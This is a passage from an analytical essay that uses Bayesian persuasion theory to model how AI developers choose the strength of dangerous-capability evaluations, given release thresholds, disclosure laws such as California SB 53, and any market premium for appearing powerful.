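The essay warned that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every existing test and decision-makers might still find the evidence too weak to act on. In biology much of this has happened. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note that leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. All had the internet, and 77 also had the best models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers off. Of those 77, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without the models.

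This is good evidence that, for that generation of models, beating experts on a benchmark was not the same as helping a novice in the lab. It is weaker evidence that the models gave no help. Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a doubling of the success rate. Participants with the models got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and when Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models are also more than a year old. But if a benchmark flags nearly every recent model, whether or not the model would help a novice, its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and a flag should change a decision-maker's estimate of the risk only slightly.

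Better elicitation does not make a flag from a loose proxy more convincing. If extra effort lifts the 60/30 test to 90% detection and 45% false alarms, the ratio of detection to false alarms is still 2, and a flag still implies a 7.7% probability that the model is dangerous. The essay proposes working backwards from a test that would convince people, such as a trial in which novices with $50,000 and a garage-style laboratory try to make a relatively harmless virus, some of them with an AI mentor. In the simple model, Model A's developer has no reason to pay for such a trial, because a convincing flag is the only result that can hurt it.

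### A duty to test, without a minimum

Suppose a law requires Model A's developer to run a dangerous-capability test and publish the result, but lets the developer choose the test. The developer can run the 60/30 test, report honestly, and release the model whatever the result. About 31% of the time, it will report a flag. The decision-maker's average payoff is 0.60, the same as with no test, because the result never changes her action.

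California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act comes close to imposing such a duty. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that the act took effect on 1 January 2026 and that the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they deploy a new model, they must publish summaries of their assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A California Assembly committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

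The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires developers to follow their own frameworks. It therefore supports the honesty that persuasion models assume, and leaves the strength of the test to the developer. The published summaries don't change what happens to Model A, but they may still be useful, because outsiders can judge from them how weak a test was and a regulator can take that into account for the next model.

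The power to refuse release is not enough either, since Model A's decision-maker has that power and sees no reason to use it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a system in which the regulator both requires certain experiments before a product goes further and uses the data to decide whether it may. They point out that many rules require testing or disclosure without linking either to approval. One was the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, which made developers report certain test results to the government.

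A minimum standard for the test would have to cover both kinds of error. If the rule demands only a detection rate of 80%, the developer can choose a test with a false-alarm rate of 30%. A flag then puts the decision-maker's belief that the model is dangerous at exactly 10%, and release goes ahead. If the rule only caps false alarms, a test that never flags anything complies. If the rule demands at least 80% detection and at most 20% false alarms, every flag blocks release, so the developer's best choice is 80% detection with no false alarms. That test gives the developer a 96.8% chance of release and raises the decision-maker's average payoff to about 0.89.

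These rates are hard to write into a law. Doctors can measure a medical test's detection rate on patients whose condition they already know, but nobody has a stock of AI models known to be dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell list methods for identifying and measuring risk among the conditions that make drug approval work. Drug regulators know, for instance, to look for liver damage and how to measure it. A rule for AI would probably have to specify how the testing is done instead, such as the hours of expert elicitation or access to a version of the model that does not refuse, with no guarantee that this would achieve the intended detection rate.

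The decision-maker could insist on a perfect test. If she could commit to refusing Model A without one, the developer would agree, since a 96% chance of release is better than none. But if the developer still didn't run the test, refusing would give her 0 and releasing would give her 0.60, so she would be tempted to release. Henry and Ottaviani find that a regulator needs less resolve than this if she can put off her decision until she has seen more evidence. Because the company pays for the research, she then waits for stronger evidence than she would need if she had to decide at once. She no longer approves a product untested when it starts only slightly on the safe side of her threshold. If she can commit to a standard from the start, and research is free and delay harmless, she gets full information.

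### Why developers test presumed-safe models anyway

Developers do test models that few people expect to be dangerous, as OpenAI does with its automated evaluations. Curiosity, habit and product needs are ordinary reasons to do so. This testing is consistent with the result as long as it cannot block release, because a developer that is indifferent to testing may do any amount of it.

Strong tests are harder for the theory to explain. A company that sells a coding assistant needs to know how well the assistant finds security flaws, and testing this also reveals much about how well it could carry out attacks. The simple payoff curve assumes that developers use what they learn only to win release, which is false of real companies. It also leaves out their own interest in avoiding harm.

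Such reasons can sometimes outweigh the incentive against strong testing. A perfect test costs Model A's developer 4% of the value of release. If release is worth $500 million, that is $20 million on average, which a company might well pay to understand its product thoroughly. At a prior of 1%, the average cost falls to $5 million. The theory's prediction is therefore least reliable for the models that are most likely to be harmless. Clear evidence against the theory would be a developer that tested a model presumed safe, using a test with a real chance of blocking release, and published the result when it had no legal, product or reputational reason to do so.

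Weak tests can also be defended on the merits. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* accepts easier tests and weak elicitation as long as the developer is doing the full evaluation well by the time a model crosses a danger threshold. That is reasonable at a prior of 1%, where the decision-maker gains only 0.09 from a perfect test and may have better uses for the experts' time.

The proviso is hard to meet because somebody has to notice that the prior has risen. Companies' policies generally assume that warning signs will appear some time before the dangerous capability does, a gap sometimes called a safety buffer. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap may be smaller than expected, or that the warning signs and the danger may appear together. A developer with the simple payoff curve has no reason of its own to look for the change. It keeps preferring tests that cannot block release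 until the prior reaches 10%, where a perfect test is worth 0.90 to the decision-maker, more than at any other prior.

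## When a model is presumed dangerous, the developer needs a strong test

Without a test, the decision-maker would not allow Model B's release, because her 40% prior that it is dangerous is above the 10% threshold. She would also refuse if a test flagged the model, so a flag leaves the developer no worse off. A pass helps the developer only if it lowers her belief that the model is dangerous to 10% or less.

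Among 900 models like B, 540 would be harmless and 360 dangerous. The decision-maker will release the models that pass as long as no more than one in ten of them is dangerous. The developer wants all 540 harmless models to pass, and 60 dangerous ones can pass with them, since 60 is a tenth of 600. Its best test therefore never flags a harmless model and misses one dangerous model in six, a detection rate of 83.3%. This gives a model like B a two-thirds chance of release, compared with 60% under a perfect test, which only the 540 harmless models would pass.

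A test that is too weak hurts the developer far more than one that is too strong. If the test detects 82% of dangerous models, a pass leaves the decision-maker's belief that the model is dangerous at 10.7%, which is too high for release. If it detects 90%, the chance of release is 64%. A developer that is unsure how the decision-maker will rate its test should therefore aim for a detection rate well above 83.3%.

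### The required detection rate

The same count works for any prior and threshold. A share 1 − p of models is harmless and passes, and a share p(1 − e) is dangerous and passes anyway. A pass leaves the belief exactly at the threshold when the dangerous share divided by the harmless share equals t/(1 − t), the odds of danger at the threshold. Solving for e gives

e = 1 − [t/(1 − t)] × [(1 − p)/p]

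If the result is negative, the model is presumed safe and the required rate is zero. For Model A, the product of the two brackets was 2.67, the highest likelihood ratio at which a flag could not block release. For Model B, it is one-sixth, the highest miss rate at which a pass still leads to release.

| Prior | Threshold 1% | Threshold 5% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 75.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
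| 10% | 90.9% | 52.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 96.0% | 78.9% | 55.6% | 0 |
| 40% | 98.5% | 92.1% | 83.3% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 99.6% | 97.7% | 95.2% | 89.3% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 97.2% |

These rates apply to a test with no false alarms. If the test also flags 5% of harmless models, Model B's developer needs a detection rate of 84.2%, and the model's chance of release falls to 63.3%.

### Stricter thresholds

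If the decision-maker lowers her threshold from 10% to 1%, Model B's developer needs a test that catches 98.5% of dangerous models, missing only one in 66. The developer doesn't want testing any more than before, but a weaker test would no longer get the model released. The model's chance of release falls only from 66.7% to 60.6%. Among 1,000 models like B, the number of dangerous ones released falls from 67 to 6.

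Lowering the threshold from 10% to 1% matters even more for Model A. At 10%, its developer wants to avoid any flag that could block release. At 1%, Model A is presumed dangerous, and its developer needs a test with a detection rate of 75.8% to get a 97% chance of release. Requiring a test had no such effect on Model A when the developer could choose the test.

The developer may not know how strict the decision-maker is. Suppose her threshold is either 10% or 1%. A test aimed at 10% gets the model released two-thirds of the time if she is lenient and never if she is strict, while a stronger test aimed at 1% gets it released 60.6% of the time in both cases. The developer should choose the stronger test even if she is probably lenient, as long as it thinks the chance that she is strict is more than one in eleven.

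Disagreement between the two sides therefore produces more information here. This need not hold elsewhere, since Kamenica and Gentzkow show that closer alignment of interests can make the best test either more or less informative. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (Curello and Sinander, 2022) gives an exact condition for when a change in the payoff curve leads the sender to choose a more informative test. When the fact has two possible values, the change has this effect at every prior if and only if the curve becomes "coarsely more convex". Roughly, if the straight line between two points on the old curve lay on or above the curve between them, the same must be true of the new curve.

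Lowering the release threshold fails this condition, but only because of models that used to be presumed safe. Their developers were indifferent among many tests, and some may have been running an informative one that they have no reason to keep under the new threshold. If a model is presumed dangerous at both thresholds, its developer chooses a stronger test, in Blackwell's sense, at the lower one, because neither threshold's test raises false alarms and the lower threshold requires a higher detection rate.

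When more than two facts are possible, a stricter standard may also require a more detailed report. According to *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019), a stricter standard lowers what a sender can gain from any fixed number of messages and raises the number needed to avoid the receiver's default action.

This assumes that a good enough test exists. If no available test detects more than 90% of dangerous models, Model B's developer can satisfy a threshold of 10% but not one of 1%. At 1%, it would be refused release whatever the test showed, so it might as well not test. A very strict threshold could then lead to less testing than a moderate one, unless the developer can improve the tests or get the model released another way, such as by adding safeguards.

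### Why elicitation suits this test

Model B's developer wants a test that never flags a harmless model and catches a chosen share of the dangerous ones. Elicitation comes close to providing one. For example, evaluators could ask a model to break into a realistic copy of a well-defended network and check whether the attack worked. A model that succeeds has the ability, whatever prompts and tools the evaluators used. A model without the ability will fail however hard the evaluators try. Weak elicitation therefore misses dangerous models but doesn't flag harmless ones, and the developer can raise the detection rate by putting in more effort.

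The formal model in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* has the same one-sided errors. It places tests on a scale of danger and estimates a system's level as the most dangerous one at which the system succeeds. Because the model assumes that a system fails every test above its true level, the estimate can be too low but never too high. The chance of detecting that a system has crossed a threshold is 1 − exp(−S), where S is the total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the system's true level. Model B's developer needs an S of about 1.8 at a release threshold of 10%, and about 4.2 at 1%. Each halving of the miss rate requires adding about 0.7 to S.

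In this model, a system that has only just crossed the threshold is hard to detect because few tests lie between the threshold and the system's true capability level. A detection rate of 83.3% is therefore an average over dangerous systems, some far past the threshold and some barely past it. If Model B is more likely to be barely past it, the developer needs much more sensitive tests to reach the same average.

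The two developers also want different tasks. Model A's developer could tolerate a loose proxy that flagged 30% of harmless models, because the flags changed nothing. Model B's developer loses ten releases for every nine harmless models that the test flags by mistake, since one dangerous model could have passed with them. So it has a reason to use a realistic trial instead of a benchmark that nearly every recent model beats. The trial also has to be large, because a worried decision-maker could reasonably still be worried after one as small as the laboratory study by Hong and colleagues.

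The developer also has to convince the decision-maker that its elicitation was thorough, and unlike Model A's developer, it can gain by exaggerating how strong its test is. Suppose it runs a test that detects half of dangerous models and says that the test detects 83.3%. If the decision-maker believes this, she approves release 80% of the time, instead of the 67% she would with a test that really detected 83.3%. She thinks she is breaking even, but 200 of every 1,000 such models are dangerous and get released, so her average payoff is −1.2.

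### Tests with equal error rates

Not every test can avoid false alarms. Suppose the developer must choose from tests that are equally accurate in both directions, so that a test with 90% accuracy flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. A pass wins release if

accuracy/(1 − accuracy) ≥ [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − t)/t]

For Model B the right-hand side is 6, so the accuracy must be at least six-sevenths, or 85.7%. The chance of release is 57.1% at that accuracy and 60% with a perfect test. Among 1,000 models like B, each extra percentage point of accuracy clears six more harmless models and flags four more dangerous ones. The developer gains two releases per point, so it prefers the perfect test.

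When more than half of the models are dangerous, greater accuracy lowers the chance of release. At a prior of 70%, each extra percentage point of accuracy clears three more harmless models and catches seven more dangerous ones per 1,000 tested. The developer therefore prefers the least accurate test that is sufficient for a pass to lead to release. That test is 95.5% accurate and gives the developer a 31.8% chance of release, compared with 30% under a perfect test. In general, when a model is presumed dangerous, its developer prefers a perfect test if the prior is below one half and the least accurate sufficient test if it is above. At exactly one half, the developer is indifferent among all sufficient tests.

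This restriction matters much less if the developer can repeat a test and stop when it likes. *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005) studies a person who decides how much evidence to collect when every finding becomes public immediately. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the evidence in the later published version as a sequence of symmetric signals. Here, that means repeated tests with equal false-positive and false-negative rates.

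Suppose Model B's developer repeatedly runs a test with 70% accuracy, publishes every result, and asks for release once passes outnumber flags by three. The belief that the model is dangerous is then about 5%. A lead of two would leave it at 10.9%, just too high for release. A harmless model eventually reaches a lead of three, so the procedure never permanently blocks one. A dangerous model reaches it with probability (3/7)³, or 7.9%, so the procedure catches 92.1% of dangerous models, even though each test is wrong 30% of the time in both directions. Model B's overall chance of release is 63.1%.

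The calculation holds even if the decision-maker knows exactly what the developer is doing, because her belief depends only on the published results. However, it requires the errors to be independent. If a model fails because the evaluators never gave it a suitable tool, it will keep failing, and repeating the test provides little new information.

### What the decision-maker gains

Model B's developer runs a much more informative test than Model A's, but the decision-maker is no better off for it. Of 1,000 models like B, the developer's best test leads her to release about 667, of which about 67 are dangerous. She gains 667 from the releases and loses 10 on each dangerous model, so her gains and losses cancel. Her average payoff is zero, the same as if she had refused every model without looking at the results.

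The decision-maker ends up with nothing because a pass leaves her indifferent between releasing and refusing. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same in a sales example. A dealer may tell some buyers that a car does not suit them, which makes the rest more willing to buy, and the dealer does best when they are only just willing. The dealer then takes all the buyers' gain from the purchase. They add that this would not hold if the dealer had to choose from a limited family of tests. If the test must have equal error rates, for instance, Model B's developer chooses a perfect test and the decision-maker gets 0.60. At a prior of 70%, however, the developer picks a test that leaves her just willing to release, and she gets zero again.

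Limiting how much the developer can find out does not help the receiver. In *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion* (Ichihashi, 2019), a third party sets the most informative test available, and the sender may then choose that test or any weaker one. If the sender prefers the same action whatever the truth, the receiver is no better off than if she had acted on her prior alone, wherever the third party sets the limit. The rule of equal error rates works differently because it also removes most of the weaker tests.

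The test is strong in that it moves beliefs far, from 40% to either 10% or 100%, but this is a poor guide to how much the test is worth. The same test would be worth 0.33 to a decision-maker who loses only 2 from a dangerous release, since it would raise her payoff from 0.20 to 0.53. If the decision-maker thinks the loss is 10 but it is really 20, using the test leaves her with a payoff of −0.67. The developer fits its test to her stated threshold, so if she sets the threshold too high, she releases more dangerous models than she should. A perfect test would protect her from the effects of that mistake.

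She can get more if she can commit to a rule in advance. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a receiver who promises to take the sender's least preferred action whenever any doubt remains can force him to reveal everything. Model B's developer would then run a perfect test, and she would get 0.60. The promise is hard to keep, because if the developer presented a model with a 5% probability of being dangerous, she would give up an expected gain of 0.50 by refusing it.

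A legislature could instead appoint an official stricter than itself. Suppose the legislature's loss from a dangerous release is 10 and the official's is 100, so she approves a release only if the probability of danger is below about 1%. Refusing at 5% is then in her own interest, so she needs no special resolve to do it. The developer runs the test that detects 98.5% of dangerous models, and the average payoff is zero for the official and 0.55 for the legislature.

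The decision-maker would also benefit from being able to check the result herself. Suppose she can run a perfect test of her own at a cost of 0.09. If a pass leaves her believing that the model is dangerous with probability q, her test would save her 9q on average, so she will run it whenever q is above 1%. The developer does slightly better if she doesn't run it, because a test that leaves q at 1% after a pass gets the model released 60.6% of the time, compared with 60% under her perfect test. The developer therefore runs a test with 98.5% detection, and she gets 0.55 without running her own. This fits a result of Matyskova's, reported by Kamenica, that when the receiver can investigate further at a cost, the analysis can assume that she never does. In general, the threat of further investigation can leave the receiver better or worse off.

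A limit on the number of releases can have a similar effect. Su, Kempe and Subramanian (2021), in *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals*, begin with a professor who praises two of his students equally until he learns that the hiring committee can interview only one. They prove that, with two possible facts and two possible actions, a tighter limit on how often the receiver may take an action never makes her worse off, provided the limit would still let her act correctly if she knew the truth. The sender may want the same action whatever the truth, but he must want it at least as much when it is correct as when it is a mistake. For example, the professor may want a weak student interviewed, as long as he would be at least as glad to see a strong one interviewed.

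If the decision-maker could release at most 60 in every 100 models like B, a dangerous model that passed would only take the place of a harmless one, so a developer with even a slight preference for releasing harmless models would choose a perfect test. A quota makes little sense for a single release, though it might make sense for a regulator with many applications. Su and colleagues give an example with three possible facts in which a tighter limit leaves the decision-maker worse off.

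### As successive models raise the prior

A decision-maker who expects each generation of models to be more capable will start from a higher prior each time. With a release threshold of 10%, the developer's best test changes as follows:

| Prior | Required detection rate | Chance of release | Dangerous models released per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0 | 100% | 40 |
| 10% | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| 11% | 10.1% | 98.9% | 99 |
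| 20% | 55.6% | 88.9% | 89 |
| 40% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 67 |
| 70% | 95.2% | 33.3% | 33 |

The developer's attitude to testing changes abruptly at the threshold. At a prior of 9%, the developer wants to avoid any flag that could block release, but at 11% it cannot get the model released without a test. The strength of the test it needs rises more gradually. At 11%, a weak test that catches one dangerous model in ten is enough. The required detection rate passes one half before the prior reaches 20%.

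The number of dangerous models released is highest when the prior is exactly at the threshold. Below the threshold, the decision-maker releases every model, but fewer of them are dangerous. Above it, the developer has to catch more of the dangerous ones. The developer's choice of test therefore poses the greatest danger when a model seems just safe enough, and people can easily overlook such models if they worry mainly about the most capable ones.

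The developer might also think ahead to its next model. Suppose Model B's successor will have the dangerous capability if B has it, and will otherwise gain it with a probability of 30%. If the developer uses its best test on B, the successor has a 70% chance of release after a pass and none after a flag. A perfect test raises the successor's chance after a pass to 78%, but B passes less often. Averaged over the results of B's test, the successor's chance of release is 46.7% in both cases, the same as if the developer didn't test B at all. This is because the concave closure is a straight line above the threshold, so information about B doesn't change the successor's average chance of release. Concern for the successor therefore gives the developer no reason to test B more thoroughly.

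Whether a higher prior leads the developer to prefer a stronger test depends on the payoff curve and the available tests. If a test's two error rates must be equal, the developer uses a perfect test until the prior reaches one half. Just above that, it needs only slightly more than 90% accuracy and prefers such a test to a perfect one. The accuracy it needs then rises with the prior, reaching 98.8% at a prior of 90%. Curello and Sinander prove more generally that when the fact being tested can take any value on a scale, no change in the prior leads every sender to choose a more informative test, even if all the senders have simple S-shaped payoff curves.

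## When the developer profits from a reputation for powerful models

So far, the developer has gained only from release, so a flag could at best leave it no worse off. But a flag is also evidence that a model is powerful, and the developer can profit from that. A security agency might want access to a model that a regulator would keep off the open market, and investors might value a company more highly for having built it. The capability premium (a) is what the developer gains in these ways when people believe its model is powerful enough to be dangerous.

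Something like this premium probably exists. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies have an incentive to publish evaluation results because the results help them market their products as more capable than their competitors'. Investors, journalists and the public rely on those results, and the companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities. Truong and colleagues write that leaderboard performance translates directly into market positioning, investment and regulatory attention. Both sources are about ordinary capability, though. A premium for danger requires the same skill to be both useful and harmful. That is plausible in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers both look for flaws, but less so for pathogens. People disagree about whether companies play up danger to sell their models.

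### A premium in proportion to belief

Suppose the developer gets 1 from release and a premium of 5 times the posterior. The premium has no effect on the developer's choice of test, even though a developer that could prove its model dangerous would earn five times the value of releasing it.

Model B has a 40% prior. With no test, the belief stays at 40% and the premium is 2. A perfect test gives a premium of 5 with 40% probability and nothing otherwise, which also averages 2. The test that Model B's developer preferred without a premium leaves the belief at 10% two-thirds of the time and at 100% one-third of the time, so the premium is 0.5 or 5 and again averages 2. Posteriors must average to the prior, so anything proportional to the posterior has the same average under every test. The developer therefore still prefers the test with 83.3% detection and no false alarms. The same holds if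 a reputation for danger drives customers away in proportion to their belief.

Kamenica and Gentzkow use this fact in an example where a lobbyist commissions a study for a politician, who will adopt whatever policy the evidence suggests is best on average. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of the truly best policy, with weight α, and a fixed extreme policy that the politician would never choose. The only term in the lobbyist's payoff whose expected value depends on the study is (2α − 1) times the square of the policy the politician adopts. He therefore commissions a study that reveals everything if α is above one half, commissions nothing if it is below, and is indifferent if it is exactly one half. How extreme the fixed policy is doesn't affect his choice, because the expected loss it causes him is the same under every study. Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2025) state the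 general point in *Persuasion and Matching* that a part of the sender's payoff that is just an average over the possible facts does not change the sender's problem.

The premium still affects what the developer wants people to believe before testing. Raising the prior from 4% to 40% increases the average premium from 0.2 to 2, far more than the developer loses when its chance of release falls from 100% to two-thirds. So a proportional premium gives the developer a reason to build models that people expect to be dangerous, but no reason to test them differently.

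A premium proportional to the belief could arise if there are many small buyers, each of whom pays once the belief passes her own threshold. At any belief, the premium is then proportional to the share of buyers whose thresholds it has passed. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, that share equals the belief and the premium is neutral, but this doesn't hold if the thresholds bunch together. The argument also requires that buyers know which test the developer ran and start from the decision-maker's prior, and that the developer knows no more than the market does.

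### Buyers who all need the same persuasion

Now suppose that every buyer is willing to pay for restricted access once the probability that the model has the dangerous capability reaches the same threshold, *k* = 0.5. This would happen, for example, if access costs 1 and is worth 2 to a buyer if the model has the capability and nothing if it doesn't. The developer's payoff is then 1 up to the release threshold of 10%. It is zero between 10% and 50%, where the regulator refuses release and buyers won't pay, and it equals *a* from 50% upwards.

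If a is below 1, the preferred test doesn't change. The concave closure is flat at 1 up to a belief of 10%, then falls in a straight line to a at certainty. With a = 0.5, the line is at 0.78 when the belief is 50%. Buyers would pay only 0.5 at that belief, so the developer has no reason to aim for it. Model B's developer keeps its old test and now gets 0.5 after a flag instead of nothing. It could get more flags by also flagging harmless models, but each extra flag would replace a release worth 1 with a premium worth 0.5.

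Above 1, a harmless model is worth more flagged than released. The closure now rises in a straight line from 1, when the belief is zero, to a at 50%, and is flat after that. The best test therefore has posteriors of 0 and 50%. It never misses a dangerous model, and it flags as many harmless ones as it can while still persuading the buyers. For a prior p below k, it is worth

1 + (a − 1) × p/k

to the developer. Let a be 1.5. Among 1,000 models like A, this generous test flags all 40 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, and the other 920 are released. The developer gets 0.92 from release and 0.08 × 1.5 = 0.12 from the premium. Among 1,000 like B, it flags 400 dangerous models and 400 harmless ones and clears 200.

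| Developer's average payoff when a = 1.5 | Model A (4%) | Model B (40%) | Prior of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous test, posteriors 0 and 50% | 1.04 | 1.40 | impossible |
| Perfect test | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| No test | 1.00 | 0 | 1.50 |

At a prior of 60%, the developer gains nothing from testing the model. Buyers are already willing to pay the premium of 1.5, and a pass would replace it with a release worth 1.

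A premium above 1 reverses the earlier pattern. Without a premium, the developer of a presumed-safe model avoided any flag that could matter, and the more dangerous a model seemed, the more its developer needed a strong test. With the premium, Model A's developer seeks out a flag that multiplies the odds of danger by 24, while a developer whose model people already believe to be dangerous prefers not to test it. Model B's developer needs a test under both payoff curves, because a 40% belief that the model is dangerous is too high for the regulator and too low for the buyers.

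Model B's developer previously wanted a test that missed a few dangerous models and never flagged a harmless one. Now that it earns a premium when its model is flagged, it wants a test that catches every dangerous model and also flags some harmless ones. This is the same problem as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's opening example, where a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The posteriors are also the same, with the probability of danger at 0 after a pass and 50% after a flag.

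In practice the developer would want thorough elicitation, so that no dangerous model failed to show what it could do, combined with tasks loose enough for some harmless models to manage them. How loose depends on the prior, since the best false-alarm rate is p(1 − k)/[(1 − p)k]:

| Prior | False-alarm rate of the developer's best test (a = 1.5) | Decision-maker's average payoff from that test | Her payoff if there is no premium | Her payoff from a perfect test |
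|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 4% | 4.2% | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 11.1% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 25.0% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 66.7% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 60% | no test | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

(The fourth column assumes that the developer of a presumed-safe model runs no test when there is no premium.)

The decision-maker does better when the developer wants its model to look dangerous, at least for every prior below 50%. Every model that passes is harmless, so her only loss comes from harmless models that the developer has flagged as dangerous to make money.

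The result is fragile, though. The decision-maker's payoff doesn't count any harm from the restricted access that the developer sells. The result assumes a fixed prior, although the premium gives developers a reason to build dangerous models. It also relies on a test that catches every dangerous model. If the best available test misses one in ten, Model B's developer can still earn 1.39, but the decision-maker's payoff falls from 0.20 to 0.09.

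### When the premium is large enough

The condition a > 1 can hold even when the premium is smaller than the value of unrestricted release, because a includes everything the developer gets after a flag. That may include part of the value of release, as in Astra's case. A developer that keeps 0.9 of that value after a flag needs a premium of just over 0.1 for its preferred test to switch. If regulators respond to flags with mild restrictions, even a modest premium could be enough.

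How much the developer exaggerates depends on how sure buyers need to be. If they insist on proof (k = 1), the developer's best test is a perfect one, with no false alarms. If they need to be 90% sure, Model B's developer flags 7.4% of harmless models, compared with 66.7% if they need to be only 50% sure.

A different problem arises when buyers are easier to convince than the regulator, because the developer can then have both the release and the premium. Suppose buyers pay a premium of 0.5 once they think danger is 5% likely, while the regulator still allows release up to 10%. Model A's best test has posteriors of 0 and 5%, so it flags 800 models in 1,000, of which 760 are harmless. The developer gets 1.40, against 1.00 with no test and 0.98 with a perfect one. The regulator allows every release, as she would have without the test, so her payoff stays at 0.60. A benchmark that nearly every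 recent model beats would suit this developer well, because a flag impresses buyers slightly without affecting release.

### What the buyers get out of it

The model behind Kamenica and Gentzkow's car-dealer example shows how buyers fare when a firm decides what they can learn about its product, for example through the length of a test drive or the features in a trial version of some software. A consumer doesn't know how well the product suits her. The quality of the match is a number between 0 and 1, and she buys if she expects it to be at least as high as the value of her alternative. Without more information, she wouldn't buy.

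Suppose every match quality between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the buyer's alternative is worth 0.75. If she learned the exact quality, she would buy 25% of the time. The firm does better by letting her learn only whether the quality is above 0.5. When it is, she expects a quality of 0.75 and is just willing to buy, so the firm makes a sale half the time. On average she gains nothing from buying, and she would have declined half of these purchases had she known the exact quality. The concave closure over her expected quality would allow sales two-thirds of the time, but only if she were certain in the remaining third of cases that the match was worth nothing, and in most of those cases it is worth something. When the uncertain fact is a matter of degree, this closure gives only an upper limit on sales.

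Buyers of restricted access to Model B are in the consumer's position. They pay 1 for something that is worth 2 half the time, and on average they gain nothing from the test. The firm loses the sale if it tells a consumer the product doesn't suit her, but the developer has a second product, because it can release a model that passes the test. The developer therefore exaggerates only when a flag is worth more to it than a release.

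Kamenica and Gentzkow consider their assumptions natural for sellers because the consumer sees the trial and its result. An agency that could try a model on its own networks before paying would be in a similar position. If the trial settled whether the model had the capability, the developer would gain nothing by exaggerating, because the agency would pay only if the model had it.

### Premiums that bend

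Some markets fall between the one with evenly spread buyers and the one with identical buyers. In these, either most buyers want strong evidence or most are easily impressed. To model a market where most want strong evidence, suppose the premium is c times the square of the belief, paid whether or not the model is released. Half of the buyers then need to be at least 71% sure.

The payoff curve now consists of two convex pieces, one up to the release threshold and one beyond it. The developer never wants to leave a belief partway along a convex piece, so only three beliefs are worth aiming for: 0%, 10% and 100%. The middle one is worth using if its payoff, 1 + ct², is at least as high as the line between the other two, which at t has a height of 1 + (c − 1)t. This holds when

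c ≤ 1/(1 − t)

or about 1.11 at a threshold of 10%. Below that, Model A's developer wants posteriors of 0 and 10%. It wants its model to look as dangerous as possible without losing the release, so the worst result stops exactly at the threshold. Above it, the developer wants a perfect test at every prior, whether its model is presumed safe or presumed dangerous.

With c = 1, Model A's best test catches every dangerous model and flags 37.5% of the harmless ones. It earns the developer 1.004, compared with 1.0016 without a test. But this is almost the same test that was worst for a developer without a premium, and a slightly stricter regulator would block release 40% of the time. The developer should not run it if there is more than about a 0.6% chance that the regulator is slightly stricter than she says. So a small convex premium probably has no visible effect on presumed-safe models, while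 a larger one has a big effect. With c = 2, a perfect test earns Model A's developer 1.04 and Model B's 1.40, and both will pay for it.

Suppose that most buyers are easily impressed. Let the premium be 4 × [1 − (1 − q)²] at a belief of q, so that half of the buyers need to be only 29% sure that the model is dangerous. Model A's developer was previously indifferent among the tests that couldn't block release. Now any test that moves beliefs slightly lowers its expected payoff, so it prefers not to test. Model B's developer does best with a test that moves beliefs to either 10% or 60%. This test misses 10% of dangerous models and flags 40% of harmless ones. It earns the developer 2.72, compared with 2.56 for no test and 2.20 for a perfect one. If the prior is 60% or higher, the developer prefers not to test.

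These results agree with Curello and Sinander's condition for when a sender switches to a more informative test. Adding any convex premium to a payoff curve satisfies that condition, so the developer tests at least as informatively as before, whatever its prior. With a concave premium, it tests no more informatively than before. When buyers are identical, the premium has a jump and is neither convex nor concave, and Model B's old and new tests can't be ranked by informativeness.

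### Separate tests for separate audiences

The developer would prefer not to choose between the regulator and the market. It could run a separate test for each and show each only its own. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that their method extends easily to several receivers if each receiver cares only about its own action and the sender's payoff is the sum of what he gets from each. The sender can then solve each problem separately.

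Suppose investors pay 1.5 once they are 50% sure, whatever the regulator does. Model B's developer shows the regulator the test with 83.3% detection and no false alarms, which wins release two-thirds of the time, and shows investors the generous test, which wins the premium 80% of the time. Together the two tests are worth 0.67 + 1.20 = 1.87, compared with 1.40 for the best public test. Model A's developer shows the regulator nothing and investors the generous test, and gets 1.12 instead of 1.04. Secret tests also let small premiums have an effect that they lack with public tests. With a premium of only 0.5, Model B's developer gets 1.07 from separate tests and 0.83 from a public one.

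The two audiences then hold very different beliefs about the same model. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020) examines which beliefs several people with a common prior can hold at the same time. In 467 of 1,000 cases like B, the regulator thinks the probability of danger is 10% and investors think it is 50%. Of those models, 67 (about 14%) are dangerous.

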